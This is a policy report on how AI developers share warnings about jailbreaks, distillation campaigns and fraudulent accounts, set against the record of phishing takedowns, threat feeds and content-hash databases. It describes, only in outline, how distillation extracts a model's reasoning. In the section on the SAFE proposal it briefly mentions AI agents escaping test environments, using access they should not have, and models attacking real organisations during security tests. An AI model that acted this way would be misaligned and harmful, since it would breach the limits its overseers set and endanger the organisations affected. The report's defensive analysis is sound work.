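Repeating a weak warning can make it look stronger than it is. If provider B flags an account only because of provider A's warning and then reports the account to provider C, C may believe that A and B discovered the attacker independently. NIST points out that anonymous contributions increase this risk, because recipients can't check whether two reports come from separate sources. B's report should state whether B found any evidence of its own.

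## Exchanges that AI companies already run

Provider A can warn its competitors quickly only if they have already agreed on a channel. Six large American companies have had one since March 2025 through the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. From the start, the founders wanted it to set up secure ways to share safety information, but its staff and the companies' lawyers needed about a year to work out what competitors could tell each other.

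### The agreement of March 2025

The agreement is voluntary and deliberately narrow. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers serious risks to national security and public safety, such as chemical and biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Members may exchange three categories of information.

| Category | What it covers | Examples |
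|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Weaknesses that undermine a model's safety, security or intended function | Jailbreaks, tampering with training data |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it | Suspected attackers, their methods, indicators |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities of a model that could cause large-scale harm | Help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, acting autonomously |

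The third category gives developers a way to warn each other about dangerous capabilities, which standard threat-intelligence formats handle badly.

The agreement also restricts how recipients use the information. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses. Members may use what they learn to detect threats, monitor for misuse, fix vulnerabilities in their own systems, strengthen safeguards and prepare for incidents. They may also use it to test models, train them to behave more safely, do safety research and write internal safety policies.

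Suppose A sends B 500 jailbreak prompts. B may add them to its tests, adjust its filters and train its model to refuse them. It may not use them in a sales presentation to show that A's model is easy to manipulate, since that has nothing to do with safety. It also may not use them to extract training data from A's model.

The Forum set up legal and technical arrangements to protect members' intellectual property and comply with competition law. The narrow categories of shared information help with both, because a list of jailbreaks needn't contain anything about prices, customers or product plans. But none of the Forum's updates explains how anyone would notice a breach of these arrangements. If company A shares prompts that help company B improve its filters, those prompts also show B where A's model is weak, and A can't see what B's engineers do with that knowledge.

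### What the members have shared

As of June 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* listed only three public updates on the channel, including the original announcement.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members' exchanges had included security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the channel to develop resources on dual-use prompts, which can serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. For example, a student or someone planning an attack might ask how a virus enters human cells. The resources include guidance on how models should answer such prompts and datasets for testing whether they follow it.

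In May the Forum added that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It gave no example of an improvement and no count of warnings, jailbreaks or banned accounts. The members clearly use the channel, but outsiders cannot tell how often they send warnings.

The Forum could publish more without exposing anyone, such as yearly figures on how many warnings members sent, how long they took to arrive and how many led a recipient to find something in its own records. For jailbreaks, a member could measure the benefit directly. If A sent B 500 prompts, and 200 worked on B's model when they arrived but only 20 still worked a month later, their success rate would have fallen from 40% to 4%. B would have to compare this fall with any change in the success rate of jailbreaks it had not received, in case its defences were improving anyway.

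In November 2026 the Forum published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes in detail. The draft closely resembles the scale that Anthropic proposed in July and asks the same four questions about a jailbreak, with zero to three points for each. It gives most weight to how much the jailbreak adds to attackers' existing abilities. A jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic gets zero points on that question, because criminals already sell that service. If members adopt the draft, B will no longer have to guess what A means by a "severe" jailbreak. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and has advised companies not to rely on the draft yet.

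### Sharing against distillation

The original agreement was about weapons and cyberattacks, and neither its announcement nor the February 2026 update mentions distillation. A week after that update, the Frontier Model Forum published its brief on distillation. According to the brief, someone can copy a model's reasoning by asking it to show its reasoning on hard problems, to criticise and improve a piece of reasoning, or to grade another model's answers and explain the grades.

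All of these have innocent uses, so a defender also needs to know which accounts are linked and who runs them, information that companies won't put in a public brief.

In April 2026 Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation, identify the people behind it and stop them. Hindustan Times carried the report in India as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. Bloomberg's sources said the companies were still withholding some information because they were unsure what competition law allowed.

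Distillation fits the agreement reasonably well. Copyists who use fraudulent accounts gain unauthorised access to a model, which makes them a threat under the Forum's definition. Distillation fits the permitted uses less clearly, because these all concern safety and security, while distillation also threatens the companies' income. One of Bloomberg's sources said US officials estimate that it costs American developers billions of dollars in annual profit. The risk that copied models lack safeguards is a safety reason for sharing, but sharing also serves the members' commercial interest.

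Bloomberg named only three of the six members as participants. If Amazon and Microsoft did not take part, the exchange lacked the two companies that can read the prompts on Bedrock and Azure.

The cooperation did not stop the copying in its first months, when Alibaba and DeepSeek ran their large campaigns against Claude. Warnings from OpenAI or Google may have helped Anthropic recognise these campaigns, but no company has published evidence that they did. When extraction from Claude fell sharply in October, Anthropic attributed the drop to its own new safeguards.

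In the best public example of one developer alerting another, Anthropic found the Kenyan political campaign after a tip from OpenAI, though that was a different kind of abuse. Investigators could send such a tip through the Forum or directly to their counterparts at another company.

### Companies outside the Forum

The Forum's members include the three largest American cloud hosts, so together the members run or host most of the leading American models. The most obvious absence is xAI, which develops the Grok models. It was still not a member in June 2026, when Meserole's *The AI Security Landscape* (2026) listed the six members for Congress and confirmed that all had joined the agreement. Yet xAI faces copying by some of the same companies that copy the members' models, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

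xAI does cooperate with the government. As Gold (2026) reported in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, it agreed in May to let a federal centre examine its models before release. Such tests may reveal weaknesses in Grok, but they don't tell xAI which payment cards a banned attacker used at OpenAI.

Membership also doesn't guarantee strong defences, because a warning only helps a company that acts on it. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI compared the safeguards of four leading models and found xAI's and Google's far weaker than Anthropic's and OpenAI's (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Google had belonged to the Forum for three years by then.

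The gap matters because an attacker can move to a provider that received no warning. In the earlier example with three providers, A's own defences and its warnings to B and C limited the attacker's gain to 50 at most. If C is outside the exchange, the attacker can gain 50 at A, 45 at B and 55 at C, so it attacks C, the provider that knows least about it. Without any sharing, it would have attacked B and gained 60. Leaving out C therefore halves the benefit of sharing, from 10 to 5.

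Many providers are in C's position. Routers such as OpenRouter are outside the Forum, as are smaller American developers and every developer based outside the United States. Six of the 12 companies that had published safety frameworks by late 2025 were not members: xAI, Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, Cohere of Canada, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum promised to try out voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of leading models, and in May it repeated that it was working to expand. But in September the Forum's *Publications* contained no announcement of a pilot, and the latest news about membership dated from May 2024. A pilot could be running unannounced, since the channel is designed for confidentiality.

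There are good reasons to keep the group small. The Forum argues that sharing depends on trust and that a narrow scope brings together the teams who work on a problem. An exchange about distillation could also hardly admit Alibaba or MiniMax, which are suspected of it. A router that earns money from every request may hesitate to expose its own customers.

However, the agreement already divides information into categories, so the Forum could open different categories to different groups of companies. For example, it could tell a router which payment cards banned attackers had used without telling it how to jailbreak members' models. A small developer might need information about jailbreaks more than card details.

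### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations led by the chipmaker Nvidia, proposed a much more open design called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Muncaster reports that the backers published a draft and asked the wider community to help write the rules.

Under the draft, an organisation could confidentially report an AI security incident or near miss. SAFE would quickly notify anyone else affected. Analysts from several organisations would then examine what went wrong with the model, its safeguards, the tools it used, the monitoring and the people in charge. They could publish the lessons as tests, detection rules or recommended settings.

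SAFE mainly covers failures of AI systems, especially agents. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently attacked real organisations during security tests, and Nvidia presented the proposal as a way to learn from such incidents. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argued that the usual system for reporting software flaws doesn't fit these incidents, because when an agent finds and uses access it shouldn't have, there may be no faulty program to repair.

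SAFE would not replace the Forum's channel. Its draft principles suit incidents such as an agent escaping from a test environment, where other companies need to know which control failed and it hardly matters which company was affected. But when someone runs 300 fraudulent accounts, other providers need the payment cards and addresses behind them, and publishing the card details would violate people's privacy and warn the attacker.

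The two designs also differ in what they share and with whom. The Forum's members receive sensitive information and promise to use it only for safety. SAFE would collect sensitive reports but publish guidance that anyone could apply, including small developers and companies that run open-weight models on their own computers. Someone who downloads a model has no provider to secure it, so public guidance may be the only kind that reaches them.

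Openness makes secrets harder to keep. Suppose each company that receives a confidential warning has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. With the Forum's five recipients, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5%.

With 120 recipients, the risk is about 70%. SAFE could avoid most of it by letting only a few analysts read the raw reports. SAFE would then depend heavily on companies trusting those analysts, some of whom might work for competitors.

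The draft proposes building that trust through independent governance, so that no single company would control the findings. It also puts learning ahead of blame, which should make companies more willing to admit mistakes. By contrast, the Forum owns its channel and is funded by its members, who have an obvious interest in keeping embarrassing incidents among themselves, though they may also be franker in a small group of companies with similar problems.

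### Published threat reports

A company can also publish what it has found. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all release reports on people who misuse their models, and these reach routers, foreign developers and small companies that private exchanges don't admit. They can also alert people outside the AI industry. Sandra Joyce, who heads Google's threat-intelligence group, told Congress in June 2026 that her team had found the first evidence of criminals using AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown software flaw (Hendrix, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, 2026). That information is useful to every company that runs software.

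Outsiders can at least partly check a published report. CNAS used Anthropic's published numbers to estimate how much training data the Chinese developers had obtained. The Forum's statement that sharing has improved its members' security contains nothing that anyone could test this way.

Published reports usually arrive late. Other companies first read about Xiaomi's March and April campaign in Anthropic's September 2026 report, about five months later. By the time a report appears, the accounts and network addresses in it are usually out of date, but a description of the attackers' methods can still help a defender.

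Attackers also read the reports, so companies leave out the details that would help other defenders most. If a company explains that it linked a group of accounts through their payment cards, the operators will use more cards next time. Companies may also avoid embarrassing a competitor. Anthropic did not name the other American developer whose model Zhipu had chosen, so that developer's customers and the rest of the industry could learn only that an American developer's defences were inadequate.

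Companies can combine a public report with private warnings. The Forum tried this on a small scale before the 2025 agreement, alerting researchers at the other member companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published threat reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, so such alerts can prevent harm. Ideally, other developers would hear about a jailbreak before it became public. Otherwise, attackers can try it on those developers' models while the developers are still reading the report.

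### Promises and practice

If sharing is in companies' interest, they might be expected to commit to it in writing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria. These frameworks are public documents in which developers explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. One criterion was whether a company promised to share specific information with other companies and governments.

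Anthropic and G42 scored 90%, Amazon 75% and Google DeepMind 50%. Seven of the 12 companies scored 25% or less, usually because they wrote that they "may" share information or did not specify what they would share. Amazon, by contrast, specified in its framework that it would exchange threat patterns, indicators and countermeasures through the Frontier Model Forum.

xAI's promises became weaker during the study. In February 2025 its framework committed the company to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases. The August version stated only that it "may notify" them.

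These scores are a poor guide to what companies do. OpenAI scored 10%, yet it was the only company to confirm that it was sharing information about distillation, and it had signed the Forum's agreement nine months before the scores came out. The criterion covers sharing with both competitors and governments, so G42 earned part of its high score by promising information to the United Arab Emirates government. A company may also keep its framework vague as a legal precaution, because a California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. However, a company that shares information without having promised to can stop at any time without breaking a commitment.

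G42 isn't a member of the Forum, but it promised to share threat intelligence with industry partners, so at least one foreign developer seems willing to take part in an exchange like the Forum's.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines these arrangements across the whole field, drawing on interviews with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, and on a workshop held to rank what AI security most needs. Better sharing of information and incidents ranked second in importance and sixth in value for money. The paper describes current practice as fragmented. It credits the Forum with coordinating some of the leading companies but identifies gaps in its membership, the depth of its security work and its day-to-day operational sharing.

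They considered fast sharing especially important in AI, because a vulnerability may become irrelevant within months as companies replace their models. Few people understand both machine learning and computer security well enough to analyse an incident, and most of them work for a handful of developers.

This assessment rests on expert opinion, since the Forum has published no data on its exchange. Several authors work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI developers. They disclosed that some of their recommendations, such as those on audits and security testing, could benefit the company. Their examples did not include information sharing, so the conflict of interest is less of a concern here.

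Gekker and colleagues favour a dedicated organisation for AI security, modelled on the ISACs of other industries. It would have its own staff and rules, and membership fees could help to pay for it. Meserole, who runs the Forum, told Congress that building on existing relationships would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions. He is probably right about speed, because six competitors have already agreed on terms and a new body would have to negotiate them again. But this helps only companies that can join the Forum, which has announced no new member since Amazon and Meta.

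## What sharing has achieved in other industries

The Frontier Model Forum publishes no results, so the best evidence on whether sharing works comes from older efforts against online crime. The closest test of the harm caused by withholding information comes from phishing, in which criminals imitate a bank's website and send emails that trick its customers into typing their passwords there. Banks hire specialist companies to get the fake sites removed, usually by contacting the web host or the company that registered the address, but these specialists can act only on sites they know about.

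### Phishing sites that only a rival knew about

For *An Empirical Analysis of Phishing Attack and Defense*, Moore and Clayton (2008) collected lists of phishing sites from two removal companies, a brand owner, an industry group and the volunteer project PhishTank. The two companies gave their lists to the researchers but not to each other, so the researchers could see what each had missed. The researchers' software checked each site until it disappeared. The table covers October to December 2007 and counts only sites that imitated a removal company's clients.

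| Who knew about the site | Firm A: sites | Firm A: average lifetime | Firm B: sites | Firm B: average lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the firm hired to remove it | 2,267 | 13 hours | 1,540 | 16 hours |
| That firm first, others later | 395 | 39 hours | 443 | 26 hours |
| Others first, that firm later | 2,225 | 51 hours | 80 | 31 hours |
| Only others | 2,219 | 112 hours | 115 | 43 hours |

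Firm A never heard of 31% of the sites imitating its clients, and learned of another 31% about 41 hours after someone else had found them. The sites it never heard of stayed up more than eight times as long as those that only Firm A knew about.

Moore and Clayton also put a price on the delay. Some phishing sites had left their visitor statistics open to anyone, and these suggested that a site caught about 8.5 victims before it was detected and another 8.5 per day after that. The consultancy Gartner put the average loss at $572 per victim. Firm A's sites would have lasted about 13.9 hours if it had known of them in time, so the ones it missed put an extra

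(112.2 − 13.9) ÷ 24 × 8.5 × 2,219 × $572 ≈ $44 million

at risk. Late discoveries added $18 million. Together they made up 53% of the $117 million that Firm A's banks had at risk that quarter. For Firm B's banks the share was only about 4%.

The researchers called the inputs "fuzzy estimates". Their data on victims also covered only the first five days after a report, so the cost of the longest-lived sites is partly a guess. The published version, *The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing* (2008), used six months of data and reached similar results. According to the researchers' summary in Light Blue Touchpaper, *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, a site lasted about five days longer if the removal company never learned of it and two days longer if it learned late. They estimated that the two companies' failure to share put $326 million a year at risk.

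This wasn't an experiment, so some of the difference may have other causes. The sites that Firm A missed may have been on hosts that were slow to act, and other people have more time to notice a site that stays up longer.

A criminal gang known as Rock Phish used web addresses that each led to about 20 fake bank sites, so getting one address suspended protected all of those banks. Firms A and B tracked these addresses constantly, but tried to remove them only when the gang was attacking their own clients. Addresses launched on days when both firms had clients under attack lasted 41 hours on average, compared with 141 hours when neither did. The firms knew about many of the addresses in both cases, so much of the difference probably came from whether anyone was paying them to act. However, many of the days when neither firm had clients under attack were in December, when hosts may also have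 responded more slowly.

*The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down* (2008), also by Moore and Clayton, found the same pattern across different kinds of material. Phishing sites on free web space lasted 4.3 hours on average when an online retailer knew of them and 115 hours when it did not. Websites with images of child sexual abuse lasted 719 hours, or 30 days, although almost every country bans such images. The British hotline that received the reports had to pass most of them to authorities or partner hotlines abroad. Moore and Clayton concluded that the motivation of whoever requests a removal matters more than the legal penalties or the criminals' tricks.

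Faster removal did not stop the Rock Phish gang. The number of hijacked machines it added each day closely followed the number it lost, with a correlation of 0.74, which suggests it replaced them automatically. A later version of its system went through about 400 network addresses a week. Similarly, sharing among AI providers may shorten the life of a reseller's accounts without shutting the reseller down.

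### Why the removal companies kept their lists

Firm B had little to gain from trading lists. It already knew of 95% of the sites imitating its clients, which were mostly smaller banks. Firm A served several large national banks and had a much less complete list. Removal companies also used how complete their lists were as a selling point. Moore tried to persuade them to share but failed, according to Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers*.

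Eric Olson, a vice president of the security company Cyveillance, argued against sharing in a comment on the researchers' summary. He said that finding phishing sites takes expensive staff and technology, and that a company that had to give the results to weaker competitors would invest in something else, leaving banks with the least competent companies.

The antivirus industry is a counterexample. Its companies also began by competing over whose product recognised the most viruses, but they have exchanged samples of suspicious code since the early 1990s. Each company still analyses the samples and writes its own detection rules, so it still has something to sell. The exchange has remained fairly exclusive, which limits free riding but makes it harder for new companies to compete. Olson rejected the comparison. His warning might hold for a law that forced companies to share everything, but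 it is less convincing for a voluntary exchange of raw data.

Moore and Clayton hoped that the banks would force the removal companies to cooperate, since the banks paid them and would benefit most. AI providers have no customers in quite that position. A business that uses Claude or GPT may want a secure service, but it loses little when somebody copies the model.

### How little threat feeds overlap

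A shared list helps most when it contains something the recipient doesn't already know. By that standard, pooling commercial threat intelligence should help a lot. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading vendors in a part of the market where a subscription costs roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. The vendors' licences forbid customers to pass the data to researchers, so one of the team became an intern at a company that subscribed to both.

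Two threat-intelligence vendors both claimed to track 22 of the same attackers. On average, their lists of indicators for these attackers had only 2.8% of network addresses, 4.0% of domain names and 2.5% of file fingerprints in common. The highest overlap for any attacker was 21%. When an indicator appeared on both lists, one vendor listed it on average more than a month after the other, though this figure is based on only 44 indicators. Four free public lists contained less than 1% of either vendor's indicators.

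One explanation is that each vendor sees only a small part of what attackers do. Suppose two vendors each list 1,000 of an attacker's network addresses, and 40 addresses are on both lists. If the lists are independent random samples, the second vendor knows about 4% of all the addresses, because it knows 4% of those on the first vendor's list. The attacker then has about

1,000 × 1,000 ÷ 40 = 25,000

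addresses, and even together the vendors know fewer than 8% of them.

But the attacker may also use different addresses against different victims. In that case, each vendor could know most of the addresses that threaten its own customers, and the other vendor's list would add thousands of entries that never match anything. Low overlap therefore suggests that sharing would help only if the first explanation is right. Bouwman and colleagues couldn't tell which one was, because they had no complete list of attackers' addresses. The phishing study doesn't have this problem, because every site that Firm A missed was imitating one of Firm A's clients.

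AI providers would also have to find out whether copyists reuse payment cards and email addresses across companies. If they do, a warning from OpenAI will help Anthropic find their accounts. If copyists buy a new set for each company, the warning will be of almost no use, and the companies would do better to exchange descriptions of the copyists' methods.

The vendors' customers didn't seem very worried about missing threats. In interviews, 14 security professionals mostly judged a feed by how much of their analysts' time it saved, and many preferred a small, carefully selected one. A small feed makes sense when most flags can turn out to be wrong, but it may also leave out most of the attackers.

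### Volunteers during the pandemic

Joshua Saxe, a specialist at the security company Sophos, founded the Covid-19 Cyber Threat Coalition in March 2020 to collect warnings about criminals exploiting the pandemic and publish them as a free blocklist. More than 4,000 people and organisations joined within three months, and companies including Microsoft and Symantec contributed data.

*Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) found that only 47 of the 738 people who had joined the coalition's group for submitting indicators had submitted any, and that ten of them had made 90% of the contributions. Most of the blocklist came from companies.

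The coalition's quality check then let just over 5% of the domains that volunteers submitted onto the blocklist. It used VirusTotal, a service that runs a suspicious address past dozens of security scanners, and automatically accepted an address only if at least ten of them had already flagged it as malicious. The check did keep out mistakes. In a sample of 250 listed domains, only three (about 1%) were legitimate sites, compared with 13% on a commercial company's pandemic list. But requiring ten earlier detections excludes nearly every new discovery, and new discoveries were the most useful thing volunteers could have added.

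Existing defences had acted against 58.4% of the domains on the blocklist before the coalition listed them. The figure was only 25.1% for pandemic-related domains, so the coalition was often ahead of other defenders on its own subject. But these domains made up less than 4% of the list, which had filled up with ordinary phishing. An AI exchange with a narrow subject and its own experts would probably find more new threats than one that collects everything.

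The effort also faded quickly. Sophos' *Lessons learned from building a 4000 member cybersecurity volunteer organization* (2020) described plans to make the coalition permanent, but by July 2020 the coalition's public channels had fewer than ten posts a day. In February 2021 the organisers said it was in "low battery mode".

PhishTank, the volunteer project in the phishing study, lasted longer but was slow. Its users voted on whether each reported site was fake, which took 46 hours on average, while employees at a removal company checked sites immediately. The users sometimes voted that genuine sites, including ebay.com, were fake. Moore and Clayton pointed out that a criminal could build up a good reputation by correctly voting against other criminals' sites, then use it to protect his own. A reseller of AI access could do the same in an open exchange by reporting its competitors.

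### Automated Indicator Sharing

The US government has run a much larger scheme, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), since 2016. This free service from the cybersecurity agency CISA passes machine-readable warnings between federal agencies, companies and other organisations. The figures come from the Homeland Security inspector general's report *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

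| Year | Indicators and countermeasures shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 million | 188 |
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

The volume fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues* reported that the inspector general partly blamed CISA for the loss of participants, because it had no strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations that supply data.

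Most of the fall in volume came from one federal partner rather than from poor recruitment. That partner supplied about 9 million indicators in 2021, roughly nine-tenths of the total. Another part of the government then took over that partner's programme, and in 2022 it supplied 16,697, according to the security training organisation SANS. Everyone else together supplied about 0.9 million in 2021 and 0.8 million in 2022. The scheme had depended on one supplier for years, but the large totals had hidden this.

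The recovery in 2024 also depended on one contributor. A cybersecurity company joined in March and supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal collection. It added more than 4 million to each, so the total of 10.3 million may count many indicators twice. If this company leaves, the volume could collapse again.

None of these figures shows whether the service stopped any attacks. An earlier inspector general's report found limited progress on the quality of the information, which matters because a million fingerprints of outdated malicious files may be less useful than one timely warning. The 2025 review asked 135 participants for their opinion, but only ten answered, all of them private organisations. Those interviewed found the service useful. The service costs about $1 million a month to run.

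CISA is working on a new strategy to recruit participants and measure quality. If it keeps AIS, it plans to connect it to a broader exchange platform. In September 2025 the agency promised to keep AIS online even if the law behind it expired, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal Cyber Tip-Sharing Platform to Stay Online if Law Lapses* (2025). Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reported that the law has since lapsed twice. Congress has revived it for short periods, and it now runs until 11 December 2026. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the law through 2035 and require the government to maintain the ability to share in real time, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

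### Terrorist videos and child abuse

Large online platforms share information about terrorist material and child abuse, and these schemes resemble an exchange between AI providers more closely than AIS does. In 2017, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube set up the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which is the model for CNAS's proposed database of hashed signals. Each member decides under its own rules what to do when a file matches the forum's shared database.

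The attack on two mosques in Christchurch in March 2019 showed the strength and weakness of this method. The attacker broadcast the killings live, and members shared hashes of more than 800 visibly different versions of the video. Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours and blocked 1.2 million of them during upload. The other 300,000 or so got past the first check, partly because people had edited the video. The figures don't separate the effect of shared hashes from that of Facebook's own hashes.

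Civil-liberties groups object that outsiders can't inspect the database, so nobody independent knows how many entries are wrong. A hash also identifies a file without its context, and the same footage may be propaganda in one post and evidence of a war crime in another. One company's mistake can lead others to remove the footage as well.

Through Lantern, a programme that the industry group Tech Coalition announced in November 2023, companies share signals about accounts suspected of involvement in child sexual abuse, such as email addresses and user names. In its pilot phase, the file-hosting company Mega gave Meta web addresses that it had removed for breaking its child-safety rules. Meta investigated and took down more than 10,000 Facebook profiles and pages and Instagram accounts. Mega's leads helped Meta find them, though Meta might have found some anyway. Under Lantern's rules, a signal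 is a reason to investigate, not proof. Critics worry about privacy and about innocent people who may never learn why several companies became suspicious of them.

Offenders do move between platforms. When Twitter suspended Islamic State supporters in large numbers in 2015 and 2016, many moved to Telegram, which was much more tolerant of them at the time. They were responding to one company's enforcement, and most moved before the shared database existed, so this is better evidence for OpenAI's argument about hardening a single provider than for the effect of sharing. A voluntary scheme is also limited because platforms that tolerate offenders, as Telegram did, have little reason to join.

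Offenders don't always need to move to another website. Moore and Clayton found that images of child abuse reappeared within 24 weeks on 41% of the websites in their 2007 data, because offenders uploaded more images or broke into the same badly secured site again.

### What AI companies can learn from this

Sharing worked best where the recipient could act on a warning and had a strong reason to, as the removal companies did when a site imitated their own clients. On this evidence, warnings about distillation should do more good when sent to developers than to routers, which have less reason to act on them.

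The useful schemes also gave paid staff time to investigate. Volunteers and automatic feeds produced a lot of material, but most of it came from a few contributors, and both the pandemic coalition and AIS shrank when contributors lost interest or left. The Frontier Model Forum has only six members, so it may depend just as heavily on one or two of them. The forum could show whether it does by publishing each member's share of the warnings anonymously.

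AI providers have a harder task than the companies that remove phishing sites. Once a fake bank page is taken down, it can't harm anyone. But when provider A bans an account, the attacker's account at provider B keeps working, and B still has to find it. The closest equivalent to a Rock Phish address is something that attackers use against several providers at once, such as a reseller's payment service or the servers it sends requests through. A warning about these could protect every provider if it led to them being shut down.

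The results are also much harder to measure. Two academics could check thousands of phishing sites because anyone can see whether a website is online, but only the provider can see whether an account is active. OpenAI and Anthropic could let researchers repeat the phishing study with their records. The researchers would identify attackers who had accounts at both companies, then compare how long the accounts at the second company lasted with and without a warning from the first. If the companies chose at random which low-risk cases to share immediately and which to share a week later, the difference would show how much sooner a warning gets an account closed.

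## Legal limits and commercial reasons for holding back

Uncertainty about antitrust law limited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google shared with each other about distillation in April 2026, and the companies wanted clearer guidance from the US government, according to Patria.cz's *OpenAI, Google a Anthropic se spojují proti čínským kopiím svých AI modelů*, which cites Bloomberg. Privacy laws are another obstacle, because they protect the customer data that a warning usually contains. A company may also prefer to keep quiet even when the law allows it to share.

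### Antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts condemn price-fixing without asking about its effects, but they judge most exchanges of information by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The agreement doesn't have to be written, so if rivals exchange data and then start to behave alike, a plaintiff can argue that they had agreed to do so.

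Two Supreme Court cases are close to the situation of AI providers. In 1925 the Court allowed cement manufacturers to exchange details of their contracts with builders to protect themselves from fraud. Some builders had ordered cement for the same job from several manufacturers at a fixed price, so that they could take more than they needed if the price rose. In 1941 the Court ruled against a guild of dress designers whose members refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. It held that competitors could not organise a joint boycott to stop the copying, even if the copying was unlawful.

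When provider A tells provider B that 300 accounts used the same 12 payment cards, it is acting much like the cement manufacturers. If A, B and C agree to refuse every customer they suspect of copying a model, they look more like the dress designers. Modern courts don't automatically condemn every joint refusal, but they are more suspicious when the companies together control something others need to compete, which could well include access to the leading AI models.

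A safety motive doesn't by itself make an agreement between competitors legal under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited that case as a reason agencies arguably can't offset harm to competition with other kinds of benefits.

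In April 2014, the Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, tried to reassure companies with a joint statement that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing" (Venable, *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information*, 2014). Their main reason was that threat information is highly technical and therefore very different from information about prices or output (Mondaq, *DOJ and FTC Issue Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information*). They also warned companies not to use an exchange as cover for fixing prices or dividing up a market (National Law Review).

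The statement remains on the Department of Justice's *Guidelines and Policy Statements* page, but it gives companies limited protection. According to Venable, it contains no safe harbour, meaning a rule that shields anyone who meets set conditions. Braverman (2014) observed in *FTC, DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement Encouraging Private Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* that it also doesn't reduce liability under privacy laws. It describes only how two federal agencies intend to act, so a customer who loses access can still sue for three times the damage, and states can bring their own cases. *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* (2026) describes the priorities a group of states set out this year.

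The 2014 reasoning applies fairly well to distillation, since a payment card or network address reveals nothing about A's prices. But CNAS points out that distillation campaigns abuse a commercial service without malicious software or a break-in, so they don't fit neatly into rules written for cyberattacks. Blocking distillation also has a more commercial purpose than blocking a botnet, because it holds back a competitor as well as protecting the company. CNAS therefore wants DOJ and the FTC to confirm that the same reasoning applies to warnings about distillation.

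### The guidance that companies asked for

Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, also asked Congress in June 2026 for clear guidance, especially on distillation. He asked about export controls as well as antitrust law because technical details about a model could count as a controlled export if they reach a foreign employee of another company.

As of 5 December 2026, neither agency appears to have issued this guidance. Companies also lack general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. DOJ and the FTC withdrew theirs in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into new ones in February 2026, according to the American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a think tank that favours deregulation, used the inquiry to ask for safe harbours for cooperation on AI safety and cybersecurity. DOJ published a memo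 with guidance on AI on 3 December, but it covers how companies should control their own use of the technology, according to Smalley's *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (2026).

In September Stanley Woodward, who heads DOJ's antitrust division, said the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 statement to cover threats from AI. He offered a meeting to any leading AI company with a concern, but none had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. This is odd if legal doubt was the reason the companies had held back since April. Their lawyers may have feared a restrictive answer, or the doubt may have been a convenient reason to share less.

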